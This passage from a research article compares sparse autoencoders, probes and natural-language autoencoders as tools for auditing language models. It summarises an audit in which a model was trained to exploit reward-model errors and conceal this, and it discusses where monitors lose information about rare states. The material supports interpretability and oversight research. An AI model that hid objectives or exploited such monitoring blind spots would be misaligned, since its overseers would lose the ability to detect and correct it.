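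A 2025 report by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind gives more direct evidence that SAEs lose information. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to a Gemma model and tested them on new datasets and jailbreaks. A linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. A probe on the SAE's decoded activations, which can use every active feature, scored 0.048 lower. The difference was only 0.002 on data like the training set, so an auditor who tested only on such data would have missed most of the loss.

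The DeepMind team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, partly because of these results. But the loss was small for the lie detectors that Moustafa and colleagues compared. All these studies concern properties that the text shows or that probably affect the model's answers, so they don't measure how much silent information an SAE loses.

### Looking for something nobody has named

Accuracy on known properties may be the wrong test for SAEs. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, because they produce a list of candidates that a researcher can search. For example, the DeepMind team used an SAE to find that only the harmless prompts in their data contained questions, which would have given their probes a shortcut. Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries with SAEs, but showed that ordinary classifiers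 could find the same problems if researchers examined the text that the classifiers responded to most strongly.

The hidden-objective audit is a harder test of discovery. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in a reward model, the system that scores a chatbot's answers during training. They used training data that included invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 such errors, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor succeeds by discovering that the model knows it is exploiting these errors.

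The output shows the odd recipes, but it might not show the knowledge behind them. A recipe would look the same whether the model added chocolate out of habit or because it predicted a higher score.

Searching the training data by meaning was a strong baseline in the original audit. In later work, automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained without them. The SAE may therefore have served mainly as another way to search those documents. A dictionary trained on ordinary text had no clear feature for such a rare concept.

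Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an NLA and an SAE, both trained only on general text. Auditors with the NLA could identify the hidden motive without access to the training data. The SAE didn't reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for exploiting a reward model. This is the kind of search Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for, so the result limits their argument. When the auditors could search the pretraining documents, though, searching them worked well on its own and the NLA added nothing.

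The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because its verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, whose weights already contained information about the Oxford study. Some of its output about the study may have come from those weights rather than from the activation, as happened with the activation oracles tested by Li and colleagues. The output of an NLA for a later layer contained no reference to reward models, which suggests that the activation also mattered.

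### What the remedies cost

Adding squared reconstruction error to the output loss is the easiest change for someone already training a dictionary on outputs. Karvonen found that it hardly affects prediction loss, and in the neutrino model it restored a feature that output training had dropped. The code may need more active features, as the downstream SAE for GPT-2 did, which makes it slower to read. The dictionary could still miss a state that is faint, rare and has no effect on outputs, because keeping it would barely reduce either loss.

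More varied training data helps with rare states. The DeepMind team closed about half the gap between SAE probes and raw probes by fine-tuning their SAEs on chat conversations. Adding the harmful prompts used to train the probes made no significant difference. Broadening the data requires more training and work to choose what to add, and an auditor who doesn't know a plan's trigger may never include that trigger in the data.

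A monitor can also read the reconstruction error alongside the code. If $\hat a$ is the decoded activation and $\epsilon$ the error, then $a = \hat a + \epsilon$, so for any linear probe with weights $w$,

$$w \cdot a = w \cdot \hat a + w \cdot \epsilon .$$

The reconstruction and the error together contain everything in the original activation. The error can matter a great deal, as it did for the truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues examined. But it has as many dimensions as the activation and no labeled features. Reading a particular property from it takes labeled examples, and anyone who has those can train a probe on the raw activation instead.

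Keeping a raw probe as well as a dictionary adds only one weighted sum of computation per activation. Most of the extra work is human, because each property needs its own examples and the probe may learn an accidental difference between them instead of the property itself.

Auditors can use NLAs to learn what to look for, but NLAs take too much compute to run on every token. The reinforcement learning stage for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each activation then requires about 500 tokens of generated text, so reading every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor could instead read descriptions of a small sample of activations, collect examples of anything suspicious, and train a probe that can run on every token.
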